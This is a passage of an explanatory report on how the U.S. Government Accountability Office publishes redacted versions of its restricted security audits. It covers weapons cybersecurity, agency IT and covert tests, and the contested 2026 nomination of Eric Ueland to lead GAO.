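This time GAO examined contracts, which it had largely left out in 2018, and found a more basic problem. It reviewed five programs: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when awarded, and none had criteria for deciding whether the contractor had met such requirements, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Contractors told GAO that requests for proposals commonly included phrases such as "be cyber resilient", which did not tell them what to build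 (HSToday). GAO's Bill Russell said in a podcast that the department cannot count on getting secure weapons if it does not ask for them properly in its contracts (GAO's *Protecting Military Weapon Systems from Cyberattacks* (2021)).

The 2021 report also shows that GAO can state how many weapons programs it reviewed and describe the types of weapon without naming them, at least when it is writing about contracts rather than break-ins.

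Only the Air Force had guidance on how to put these requirements into contracts, according to Nextgov's *Air Force Only Service to Develop Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems Contracts* (2021). GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps develop their own, as Air Force Times reported in *Pentagon struggles to add cybersecurity to weapon contracts, watchdog finds* (2021). In this report, unlike the 2018 one, GAO gave the department specific tasks that GAO could later check.

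Since November 2020, stricter rules have required all the department's acquisition programs to test cybersecurity repeatedly during development. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) shows that many programs still test late. Fewer major programs completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestone than the year before. Among programs on a faster track, meant to produce prototypes or usable weapons within five years, only four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to another track, compared with three of 12 in 2025. The low share in both years is more worrying than the drop from 25 to 21 percent, which means little with so few programs.

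GAO named some of the late programs. The Air Force plans to run two key cybersecurity tests on both the B-52 bomber's new radar and its new engines only after production begins. The department's guidance at the time recommended doing both tests during development, when flaws are easier to fix. GAO could apparently publish a named weapon's test schedule in 2026, even though in 2018 it would not identify the weapons whose test results it reported.

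Most programs also lack a strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every attempt to connect, even from inside its own network. Some told GAO they did not need one because their weapon did not connect to a network. Several officials had made a similar argument in 2018, noting that their weapons typically had no direct internet connection. GAO answered that attackers might get in through other routes, such as radio and radar receivers.

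Staffing also remains a problem. In 2018, GAO found that the department struggled to keep cybersecurity specialists, who could earn much more in the private sector. In 2026, of the 48 programs GAO assessed on workforce, 37 reported staff cuts and 33 had trouble hiring or keeping people. One program office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. The 2026 figures cover program staff in general and don't count cybersecurity specialists separately.

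GAO also left contractors' own security out of its 2018 review. The department has set up a program to certify contractors' cybersecurity, partly through outside audits. In March 2026 GAO recommended that the department assess external factors that could impede the program, and GAO's *Information Security* page still lists that recommendation as open.

The 2026 cybersecurity figures show whether and when programs test, but not how easily testers break into the weapons, so they cannot show whether two people could still take over a weapon in a day. GAO has looked at the department's testing more closely since 2018, but its September 2023 report on the subject is restricted.

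## How much does a public version tell its readers?

A public version usually names the audited agency and explains how GAO did the audit, what kinds of problems it found, how many there were and why they arose. It leaves out which systems have the problems and how someone could exploit them. Readers learn more from it than from the 2018 weapons report, which named no programs and gave no totals. But they often can't tell how serious the worst problem was.

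### Six pairs of reports

The table compares six audits that have both a restricted report and a public version. The gap is the time between the date of the restricted report and the day GAO released the public version. The agencies are the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses radioactive materials.

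| Audit | Restricted report | Public version | Gap | Recommendations: restricted | Recommendations: public | Main removals | Agency named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC information security | GAO-18-437SU, June 2018 | GAO-19-70, December 2018 | 6 months | 195 | 184 counted only, 11 summarized | System names, details of flaws, technical appendix | Yes |
| TSA covert tests | GAO-19-154C, January 2019 | GAO-19-374, April 2019 | 3 months | Not stated | 9 in full | Detection rates, vulnerabilities, screening procedures | Yes, but not the airports GAO visited |
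| FCC information security | GAO-19-247SU, September 2019 | GAO-20-265, April 2020 | 7 months | 136 | 127 counted only | Names of software and devices, details of flaws, technical appendix | Yes |
| NIH cybersecurity | GAO-21-333SU, June 2021 | GAO-22-104467, December 2021 | 5 months | 219 | 219 counted, wording deleted | System names, details of flaws, conclusions, technical appendix | Yes, but not the four parts of NIH examined |
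| NRC license checks | GAO-22-106076SU, August 2022 | GAO-22-103441, July 2022 | Public version came 1 month earlier | Not stated | 2 in full | One whole finding, details of the investigation | Yes |
| VA health data | September 2025 | May 2026 | 8 months | 13 | 13 counted | "Sensitive information" | Yes |

All six have a public version, so they are not a random sample and provide no evidence about the audits that GAO kept entirely restricted.

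GAO edited the public versions of the CDC, FCC and NIH reports in almost the same way. It deleted the names of systems or equipment, separated each flaw from the system it was in, cut some details, and dropped an appendix with the technical flaws and the recommendations for fixing them. It also told readers about these changes, which is much more informative than the phrase "sensitive information" in the VA report.

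GAO disclosed less about its recommendations to NIH than about those to CDC. In the CDC report, it paraphrased most of the 11 recommendations about how the agency managed security. *Cybersecurity* (2021), the public version of the NIH audit, omits the wording of all 66 such recommendations, although readers can infer some of them from the problems it describes.

### What readers learned about CDC

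For the CDC audit, GAO examined 24 of the agency's roughly 750 computer systems. Ten were key systems, and the other 14 were part of the network that supported them. GAO found 94 technical flaws and 11 problems with the agency's security program. Even after the removals, the public version is quite specific about what was wrong:

- Some accounts on network devices, servers and databases had weak password controls, and some users had more access than their jobs required.
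- In April 2017, about 20 percent of network devices lacked 21 software updates. The vendor considered 17 of these critical or high-risk, and the oldest dated from January 2015.
- On the servers supporting five of the systems, only about 62 percent of security settings met the required benchmark.
- Seven high-impact systems relied on a support system that CDC had rated as moderate-impact, so they depended on a less secure environment.
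- CDC did not centrally collect security records from many key devices, which made an intrusion harder to notice.
- Six of the eight systems most essential to CDC's mission had their backup site in the same metropolitan area as the main one, so a single disaster could disable both.

GAO also published reasons for the flaws. CDC officials attributed at least 41 of the 94 to gaps in quality control that had let insecure settings go unnoticed. They had left 20 flaws unaddressed because of technical constraints, such as the risk that a fix would break old software. At least 10 occurred partly because staff didn't know about a requirement or a solution.

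CDC's own checks were also unlikely to find such flaws. The security plans for the eight essential systems listed 2,818 controls, and CDC had assessed only 191 of them in depth. For a fifth of those 191, it relied entirely on interviews.

All this is enough to judge how well CDC managed its security, but not how much danger the agency was in. GAO warned that the flaws increased the risk of someone disclosing or altering sensitive information, including records of transfers of dangerous biological agents and toxins. But a reader can't tell whether an intruder could have reached those records with one weak password or would have needed to combine several flaws. GAO sorted the 94 flaws by function, with 85 under "protect", and did not publish a ranking by severity.

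### Counting fixes without describing them

GAO left all 184 of its technical recommendations to CDC out of the public version but still reported how many the agency had carried out. By August 3, 2018, about six weeks after the restricted report, CDC had fully implemented 102 and partly implemented 20. It had given GAO no evidence of having implemented the other 62. Of the 11 recommendations about its security program, CDC had partly implemented one and fully implemented none.

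These numbers are of no use to an attacker, but the public can see from them that CDC was correcting technical faults much faster than the management problems behind them. That may be because changing a server's settings is quicker than changing how an agency assesses risk. Still, if the management problems remained, new technical faults were likely to follow.

The count has several weaknesses as a measure of safety:

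- It counts recommendations, not flaws. GAO made 184 recommendations for 94 flaws, including five for a single flaw in how CDC responded to incidents. CDC had carried out four of those five, so that flaw may have remained.
- Some of the fixes were retirements. GAO noted that 14 of the 102 resulted at least partly from CDC shutting down a system, an application process and certain servers. This can be a perfectly good solution, and GAO checked the settings on the replacements, but it is not the same as a repair.
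- GAO did not necessarily test each fix. It examined documents, observed or tested the control, interviewed officials, or did some combination of these. GAO criticized CDC in the same report for relying too much on interviews, but did not say how many fixes it had tested itself.
- Every recommendation counts equally. A patch for an obscure device and a barrier around the most sensitive data would each add one to the total.

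GAO partly addressed the last problem by adding that the fixes included work on network boundaries and on monitoring for unusual activity, two areas its restricted report had called particularly vulnerable. This is useful because it links the count to severity without describing a flaw. The number of the most serious recommendations that remained open would have been more useful.

The FCC count can make the agency's fixes look faster than they were. GAO reported that by November 2019 the agency had carried out 85 of the 136 recommendations "made in September 2019". But according to an FCC letter, the agency's managing director told GAO on September 13, almost two weeks before GAO issued the restricted report, that the agency had already submitted evidence of addressing 83 of them.

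The two numbers may not cover exactly the same recommendations, and GAO still had to verify the FCC's evidence. But the FCC seems to have done most of the work while the audit was still under way. This is good news about the audit, since the agency acted without waiting for either version, but readers can't use the count to judge how quickly the FCC responded to the finished report.

NIH had fully implemented 62 of its 219 recommendations, or 28 percent, by June 2021, the month of its restricted report. GAO rounds this up to "about a third" in the short summary on its web page. The FCC's figure was 63 percent, but the two agencies had different amounts of time and outsiders can't compare the difficulty of their tasks, so these figures alone don't justify ranking NIH below the FCC.

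### When the missing part is the main result

In the information security audits, GAO removed details but kept the general findings. In the TSA audit, it had to remove the rate at which screeners miss weapons, the result most passengers would want to know.

For *Aviation Security* (2019), GAO calculated detection rates from about 12,000 covert tests in fiscal 2017 and another 3,600 in the first half of 2018. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, considered the rates classified, so GAO printed none of them and told readers that it had omitted part of one of the audit's objectives.

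The public version still included findings that were damaging to TSA. The agency's inspection office had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a new process for fixing them, and none had been formally resolved by September 2018. TSA sometimes took up to seven months to assign an office to begin the work. GAO also found that a second TSA office could not ensure the quality of its test results.

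That last finding makes the missing rates a little less important. TSA later concluded that the results its headquarters and airport staff had collected were not reliable enough for national analysis. A published rate based on those tests could have given passengers a precise but wrong idea of their safety. This concern does not apply to the inspection office's own tests, since GAO found the office's reports on them generally consistent with good practice.

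The public has sometimes learned a failure rate from a leak instead. Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* reports that when ABC News asked a source about a classified report on similar tests, the source said a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark". The classified report came from the Department of Homeland Security, not GAO. A leak like this gives the public a rough number but no good way to check what the testers tried or how many times.

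The NRC audit is unusual because GAO published how its investigators had managed to buy radioactive material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) explains that they set up shell companies, forged a license and bought from two vendors. Each purchase was a "category 3" quantity, enough to cause permanent injury. They refused the deliveries, so the material went back to the sellers. GAO added that a criminal might combine several such purchases to reach the more dangerous category 2.

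This is the outline of an attack, and NRC had no plans for immediate corrective action when GAO published it. But the general idea was already public, because GAO had reported in 2007 and 2016 that its investigators obtained real licenses, altered them, and used them to get vendors to agree to sell radioactive material.

GAO withheld details of the investigation and one whole finding because someone could exploit them. It told readers that this finding existed, though the Yellow Book's loose disclosure rules perhaps didn't require it to. But readers can't tell whether the missing finding is a minor addition to the forged licenses or something worse.

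### What an outsider can check

Most readers will never see both versions of a report, but they can compare the titles. For TSA and NRC, the two titles are the same. The restricted NIH report's title ends in "Deficiencies That Put Mission and Public Health Data at Risk". The public title refers to further actions NIH needs to take and doesn't mention the data. GAO's list of restricted reports cuts the original title off after "Deficiencies", so the full wording is easiest to find in a footnote to the public version.

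The CDC and FCC titles also became more favorable, as GAO added "significant progress" to both. The public versions cover fixes made after the restricted ones were issued, and in them GAO still warned that the remaining flaws put information at risk, so the new titles aren't evidence that the agencies softened GAO's conclusions.

Outsiders can also look for recurring problems by comparing public versions. In the public version of a classified report from May 2008, GAO recommended that TSA document why screeners failed covert tests. In another public version eleven years later, GAO said that some testers were recording these causes inconsistently and possibly incorrectly.

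A few months after GAO credited the FCC with significant progress, the agency's inspector general published an annual evaluation. It concluded that, as of August 2020, the FCC's security program was ineffective and did not comply with the federal information security law, and it made 17 recommendations. Both assessments could be right, because GAO had examined three systems and counted repairs, while the inspector general was judging the whole program. But anyone who had read only the title of GAO's report would have had too favorable an impression of the FCC.

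Readers have to take much of the rest on trust because they can't repeat the audit. They can't confirm that a public version includes every finding in general terms, that the removed details were dangerous, or that a flaw counted as fixed is gone. GAO's independence and auditing standards are good reasons to believe GAO, and the agency said it also followed those standards in preparing the public version of its TSA report.

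### Are public versions too thin?

Nextgov's *IRS Still Has Dozens of Cyber Fixes to Make From Last Year* (2019) reported that the public version of an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) "offered few details on specific vulnerabilities" but did show the scale of the problem. The IRS had yet to fully carry out 127 recommendations, all but 20 of which predated the latest audit, so readers could tell that most of the weaknesses were old.

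The FCC report led to similar coverage. Axios' *FCC needs to fix its cybersecurity practices, GAO finds* (2020) mostly gave counts and general categories. *The FCC needs to address basic cyber hygiene issues* (2020), from the defense technology publication C4ISRNET, was more specific, reporting that the FCC had bought cloud services without stating which security controls it needed from the provider. Other agencies could check their own contracts for the same mistake, and GAO could publish this detail because it doesn't tell an attacker how to get in.

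The trade publication FedScoop was able to list NIH's problems with encryption, updates and training, and to report that two systems had incomplete contingency plans (*NIH’s core security functions remain deficient*). A voter or journalist asking whether NIH manages its security competently could make do with that, though a security specialist at another agency would probably want much more.

Congress has the full text, so somebody outside the agency can check everything, provided a committee is interested and has staff with the time and clearances to read the report. But members of Congress can't quote protected passages in public, so they need a public version too. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, for example, one speaker used the public TSA report to point out that TSA had formally resolved "none" of the nine vulnerabilities.

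The public can follow what happens to some of GAO's recommendations. For public recommendations, GAO's website gives the wording, whether the agency has carried them out, and often an explanation. This works well for the TSA and NRC audits, where GAO published the recommendations in full. For the CDC, FCC and NIH audits, which had many secret recommendations, GAO's web pages give only totals from around the time of each audit, so readers can't follow what happened afterwards.

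Those three audits produced 550 recommendations, none of which the pages track individually. CDC planned to finish its technical fixes by September 2020, the FCC by April 2021, and NIH by the end of 2022, according to MeriTalk (2021). The pages don't show whether the agencies met those dates.

GAO could at least update the totals. In a letter to the State Department's chief information officer, GAO counted 95 open recommendations, including sensitive ones. It also reported that the department had taken significant action on most of the technical recommendations from a November 2024 report. GAO could give a similar update on CDC without describing any of the 184 fixes.

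GAO publicly tracks all nine recommendations from its covert testing audit and reports that TSA has carried them out. But the published explanations don't show whether TSA fixed the nine vulnerabilities or whether screeners now find more weapons. They show that TSA improved its process. For example, GAO closed the recommendation to set deadlines for dealing with vulnerabilities after TSA adopted rules that included choosing someone to lead the work within 60 days.

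The tracking shows a lack of progress at NRC. GAO's page for the report listed both recommendations as still open in March 2026, more than three and a half years after GAO published them. NRC's commissioners failed to reach a decision in 2024 on a rule that would require sellers to verify category 3 licenses. The agency also postponed work on making licenses harder to forge, which it now expects to finish in early 2027.

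GAO returned to the subject in 2024 and found that NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012 (GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*). GAO had publicized and tracked the problem for years without getting NRC to fix it, and this time it suggested that Congress consider ordering NRC to act.

### Are they too late?

When GAO issued the restricted report first, readers waited three to eight months for the public one. GAO dated the public version of its FCC report March 25, 2020, but released it exactly 30 days later, which suggests that a requester had GAO hold the finished report for the full time allowed.

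But much of the information was already old when GAO issued the restricted reports. GAO saw the missing updates at CDC in April 2017, 14 months before the restricted report and 20 months before the public one. Some of its NIH evidence dated from 2019, about two years before the public report. So the audit itself accounted for more of the delay than removing the sensitive material did.

GAO can also publish much faster. The NRC public version came out before the restricted one. The two IRS reports probably came out together. GAO's list dates a restricted IRS security report July 18, 2019, a Thursday, and Nextgov reported that GAO released the public version on a Thursday that month.

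The best argument for waiting, which applied to VA, is that the agency can make repairs first. But GAO did not wait for all the fixes. At GAO's last count before publication, CDC had shown no evidence of progress on 62 technical recommendations, and NIH had not yet even partly implemented 43 of its 219. GAO was relying mainly on the removal of sensitive details to keep those systems safe. If that was enough, GAO could probably have published the findings sooner, once the agency had cleared the text, and added the count of fixes later.

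## Do Republicans and Democrats both trust GAO?

Both parties mostly trust GAO's factual audits, including those on security. GAO's legal opinions on federal spending are much more contentious, and the White House budget office rejects them outright. That dispute now extends to who runs GAO, because in November 2026 President Trump nominated a senior budget office official as Comptroller General.

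Arguments about trust in GAO often conflate whether both parties use it, whether they believe its audits, and whether they accept its legal opinions on spending. A senator can request an audit without fully trusting GAO's findings, or can believe its findings on airport screening but think it has misread the budget law. For a security audit, it matters most that both parties believe the findings. But a dispute over GAO's legal opinions could still damage its audits, because the same person is responsible for both.

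### Who asks for audits

Both parties use GAO. In 2026, House Republicans Brian Babin of Texas and Jay Obernolte of California asked it about AI laws, and August Pfluger, another Texas Republican, asked about terrorists' use of AI. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked about malicious uses of AI. The Republican requests came in the same year that a Republican president's budget director called GAO "hyper partisan".

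Members of both parties have also backed GAO's security audits. When GAO published its 2018 weapons report, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee publicized the findings. Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, requested the audit of veterans' health data.

A request is only weak evidence that a member trusts GAO, though. The member gives up nothing by asking, and some members probably ask because they expect the answer to embarrass the other party. The AI requests are slightly better evidence than most, because it is hard to predict which party the answers will help.

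GAO gives requests from the minority party the same weight as requests from the majority, so the party out of power in Congress has a good reason to want a competent GAO. Republicans will be in the minority from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Whether lawmakers believe the audits

Some of the best evidence comes from Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee handling Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO. *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Paul, while defending the selection process, acknowledged bipartisan agreement that GAO "does a good job and is objective". Paul complained that waste and fraud had grown under the previous Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, but he blamed Congress for not acting on GAO's recommendations and did not accuse GAO of getting its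 facts wrong.

Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, also praised GAO's audits. He cited a November 2026 report on a warehouse in suburban Detroit that the Department of Homeland Security had bought to use as a detention facility. GAO found that the department had paid up to five times the property's value. The building turned out to be unsuitable, and Peters said the department would have to sell it at a significant loss. He called this the kind of work that members of both parties rely on.

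Dodaro's last appearance before Congress as head of GAO was similarly friendly. In December 2025, James Lankford, a Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on how to get more of GAO's recommendations carried out. In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, John Fetterman (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thanked Dodaro and his team for their reports. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, titled its account of the testimony *Comptroller General Dodaro’s Final Testimony Underscores Why Congress Needs a Strong Watchdog*.

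Praise is easy to give at a retirement, so a column in the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, may be better evidence. *Senate and Trump on a collision course* called GAO a thorn in the president's side but also credited it with exposing cost overruns long before the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, existed.

Agencies and Congress carry out more than 70 percent of GAO's recommendations, which suggests that officials usually find them reasonable. But an agency may fix a problem only because a committee is pressing it to.

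The rate at which agencies act can also fall for reasons unrelated to partisanship. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* reports that GAO's return on investment and its success in getting agencies to act promptly both declined between 2019 and 2024, by GAO's own measures. The foundation, a think tank that wants GAO reformed, adds that some people question whether the shift to remote work played a part. Those years cover parts of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, so one party's hostility would not easily explain the whole decline.

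The clearest evidence against broad trust in GAO's audits is that the Department of Agriculture rejected one as partisan in 2026. GAO routinely publishes and answers agencies' objections to its findings. A charge of partisanship is harder to answer because it concerns the auditors' motives, and more evidence may not help. One rejection doesn't show that agencies in general have stopped trusting GAO. But if other departments made the same charge, they could dismiss unwelcome findings without addressing them.

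### The dispute over withheld money

Most of the hostility comes from a different part of GAO's work, its role under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who does not want to spend money that Congress has appropriated can ask Congress to cancel it. The president can hold the money back for 45 days while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree.

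In a "pocket rescission," the president sends the request so late in the fiscal year, which ends on September 30, that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Congress then loses the spending it voted for even if it never approves the request.

GAO objected to pocket rescissions before Trump's second term. In 2018, after Congress rejected the first Trump administration's proposal to cancel $15 billion in spending, GAO said that a pocket rescission would be illegal, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). Trump still used a pocket rescission in 2025 to cancel nearly $5 billion. In September 2026, GAO said that another, for $810 million, was illegal.

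Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, answered on X that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal assessments depended on whether a Democrat was president. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports this exchange and the administration's broader argument that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because it belongs to the legislative branch.

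The broader argument is partly right. GAO can't order an agency to spend money, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that the Comptroller General could not exercise executive power over spending cuts, because Congress can remove the holder of that office. But these limits on its power over the executive branch don't make GAO's reading of the law wrong or stop it from giving Congress its opinion.

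A 1974 law lets the Comptroller General sue the executive branch for illegally withholding funds. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that nobody else may have standing to sue, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026). GAO has repeatedly found violations but had not sued by the time of the nomination.

Dodaro rejected the charge of bias and denied that GAO was against the president's agenda. "The worst thing for GAO is to look like you have an agenda," he said in an interview quoted by Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site. He said most of GAO's work on the subject responded to actions the administration had already taken.

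GAO's record provides a rough check on Vought's charge. The 2018 opinion supports GAO, because GAO's position on pocket rescissions has stayed the same. In 2014, under President Obama, GAO found that the Pentagon had broken the law by spending money on exchanging Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. In 2020, it found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld military aid to Ukraine.

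The best example for Vought's side is GAO's 2021 finding that President Biden's pause in border wall spending was not an illegal impoundment. GAO said the delays came from steps needed to carry out the program, such as environmental reviews. Republicans who had seen GAO rule against Trump over Ukraine could reasonably suspect favoritism. But GAO has ruled against presidents of both parties, so the charge of bias looks too strong. Counting the violations under each president wouldn't settle whether GAO is biased, because Trump has claimed much more freedom to withhold money.

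Rosenberg reports that lawmakers from both parties have recently urged GAO to sue the administration. Some Republicans in Congress therefore accept GAO's view of the law, or at least want a court to decide. The main division in this dispute may be between Congress and the White House rather than between the parties.

OMB's refusal to cooperate may damage audits more than its insults do. It has turned down GAO's requests for information, calling them "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive". GAO can publish a legal opinion based largely on public facts, but it can't audit a computer network without seeing how it is set up. Trump himself signed a law in 2017 that strengthened GAO's right to agency records.

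### The attempt to halve GAO's budget

In mid-2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget for fiscal 2026 roughly in half, to about $415 million. Congress ultimately kept the budget level, as the Senate's version proposed.

Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the proposal shows that some of them were seriously hostile to GAO, and the outcome shows that they did not prevail. The outcome is only weak evidence of confidence in GAO, because Congress decided the matter as part of a much larger spending package.

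A cut of that size would have hurt the security audits too, whatever its motive. GAO's lawyers and security auditors share a budget, so it would be hard to punish the lawyers for an opinion on impoundment without also affecting the auditors.

### How the top job became vacant

When Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, Orice Williams Brown became acting Comptroller General because he had designated her, as the law requires. She had worked at GAO for more than 30 years and had been its second-in-command since 2021. An acting Comptroller General has all the powers of the office, according to GAO's *Comptroller General*, and serves until the Senate confirms a successor.

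Some conservatives wanted to fill the post quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026), published in January, urged Republican senators to act while they still had a majority. By its count, the Senate would be in session for just 22 weeks before the November election.

A 1980 law requires a bipartisan commission of ten congressional leaders to recommend candidates to head GAO. Presidents chose the three previous heads through this process. Each had bipartisan support, according to Peters. This time the commission never met to discuss candidates, though its members had most of a year to do so. That makes Congress partly responsible for what followed.

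Republicans lost both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. Paul then scheduled a hearing for November 19 on more than a dozen nominees, including a nominee for Comptroller General he had not yet named. On November 16, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, without first receiving a list from the commission. A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*).

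Ueland is more of a congressional insider than some headlines calling him a "loyalist" suggest. He was chief of staff to Republican Senate leaders and ran the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee for four years. He later held posts at the White House and the State Department during Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him to his current OMB job in 2025 in a 52–45 party-line vote.

No senior OMB official had been put forward to lead GAO before. The choice was especially awkward in 2026 because GAO had repeatedly found that the administration was breaking the spending law, and Ueland worked for the official leading the administration's defense.

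### Ueland's case for his independence

At the hearing, Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had helped run. He told senators "I'm not here as a plant" and said he had had little discussion with Vought about the job (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). He also said he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey".

Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, had worried that Ueland was a "partisan pick for a very bipartisan office". After Ueland gave him commitments on independence, Curtis said he would vote yes and use his oversight authority to make sure Ueland kept his word (Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026)).

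The long term helps Ueland's case somewhat. A Comptroller General confirmed in 2026 could serve until 2041, and Trump leaves office in January 2029, so for most of his term Ueland would not owe his job to the sitting president. His years working in the Senate might also make him protective of Congress.

But the same long term makes a broken promise hard to correct. Congress can remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If Ueland broke his promise, Curtis could hold hearings, but they would not undo decisions Ueland had already made.

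The first few years are also when independence would matter most, because GAO would have to judge actions that Ueland helped carry out at OMB, and he would decide whether to sue his former colleagues. Peters said that when senators asked about enforcing the impoundment law, Ueland "just parroted the president's opposition to the law". That makes a promise to be independent less reassuring, since he would have to enforce that law.

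### Objections from both parties

Democrats objected immediately. Senator Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, said it would be "lunacy" to give the post to someone who spent his days finding ways to defy Congress. Murray and Peters would probably oppose almost any official who worked closely with Vought, so their objections alone are weak evidence of how Ueland would run GAO.

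In a November 30 open letter, 540 former GAO staff criticized the hurried process and the lack of bipartisanship. They warned that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, also argued in a *Fortune* article that the law requires the commission to send the president a list.

More than 20 former inspectors general opposed the nomination as well, according to a blog post, Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*.

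Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the Republican who mattered most. He was retiring, so he had little to fear from Trump. He first faulted OMB for not proving the savings Trump had claimed for DOGE. Then, on the evening of the hearing, he said he would not let Republicans confirm Ueland in a single vote with other nominees. He doubted that Ueland could resist pressure from the people who had put him there, and said, "I think we need somebody more independent for that office to have credibility."

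By December 2, Tillis was saying that the problem was the process, not Ueland himself, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). He may have been softening a personal criticism. Still, a proper search by the commission would address only the objection to the process, since it could not remove Ueland's ties to Vought.

### Where the nomination stands

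The committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 on December 1, with every Democrat opposed. Republican leaders then left him out of the package of nominees they hoped to confirm before the end of the year. They could still hold a separate vote, but the Senate had little time left, and Majority Leader John Thune acknowledged scheduling one would be difficult.

On December 4, Tillis again refused to let the Senate speed up Ueland's nomination, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). He called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms. He described Ueland as a "wonderful human being" but complained that nobody had consulted Democrats. Raw Story also reports that he worried Ueland would be the only official able to sue OMB on behalf of Congress.

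The nomination was therefore still pending but in trouble in early December. If the Senate doesn't vote before the current Congress ends in January, Trump would have to resubmit it to a Democratic-controlled Senate.

Hassan, who asked GAO about malicious uses of AI, takes over the committee that month. She plans to look for a nominee both parties can support. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has also committed to a bipartisan process (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). But the president makes the nomination, and Trump may not want anyone Democrats would accept. If they can't agree, Brown could remain acting head for a long time.

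That would keep an experienced auditor in charge. But an acting head may be reluctant to start a major lawsuit against the White House or to reorganize an office that somebody else will soon lead, even though Brown has the legal power to do both.

### When GAO got a covert test wrong

GAO can make mistakes even under neutral leadership. It made one of its most embarrassing errors in 2010, during a covert test of for-profit colleges. Most of the criticism came from Republicans and the colleges themselves.

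GAO investigators posed as prospective students at 15 colleges. In August 2010, GAO told a Senate committee that four had encouraged applicants to commit fraud, for example by giving false information on financial aid forms, and that all 15 had made deceptive or otherwise questionable statements. Democrats were then pressing for tighter rules on the industry, so the findings were politically useful to them.

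GAO issued a revised version that November. It reworded a number of examples and added context about what recruiters had told the investigators. The changes generally made the colleges look less bad. GAO kept its main counts of four and 15 and said its overall message had not changed.

Both sides had a point. Several inaccurate examples don't disprove a pattern that GAO found at every college it visited. But the examples had given the testimony much of its force, and journalists and lawmakers had been repeating them for almost four months. In a covert test the investigator is often the only witness on GAO's side, so GAO has to report exactly what each person said. A recruiter going along with an applicant's suggestion to lie is a different finding from a recruiter proposing the lie.

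Republicans in Congress demanded an explanation. GAO reviewed how the errors had happened, then reorganized its investigative unit and changed the unit's leadership. In October 2011, it published the results of another covert test, this time of online colleges. GAO credited the colleges that had followed their own policies and described those that had not, which was a fairer way to present mixed evidence.

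The correction counts in GAO's favor, since GAO published the revised text and kept running covert tests. But the colleges had advantages that most readers of a security audit lack. They knew their own recruiters, could question them, and had a strong financial reason to challenge every sentence in a public document. When GAO restricts the details of a security test, the agency it tested can still challenge an error, but outsiders usually can't, particularly if the error makes the agency look better than it is.

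### Does a security audit depend on who runs GAO?

GAO's evidence depends less on the Comptroller General than the fight over Ueland might suggest, because career staff examine the systems and Congress picks nearly all of the subjects. Neither party has an obvious political interest in whether a server has its latest updates.

GAO's past security audits give no sign that it goes easier on agencies under one party's president, though a few audits can't rule out bias. Under Dodaro, it published critical audits of security at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during Trump's first term and at the National Institutes of Health under Biden, and it treated the two agencies much alike. Under Brown, it published the findings on veterans' health data during Trump's second term.

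The Comptroller General has more influence over how audits are carried out. They can decide which audits get the best staff and how soon, and whether to press an agency that withholds records. They can also encourage auditors to contest doubtful markings, or to accept them and publish a vaguer report.

Outsiders would find such choices hard to see. For example, if GAO wrote "some critical flaws" instead of giving the number, readers would have no good way to tell whether a cautious, neutral head of the agency or a partisan one had approved the wording.

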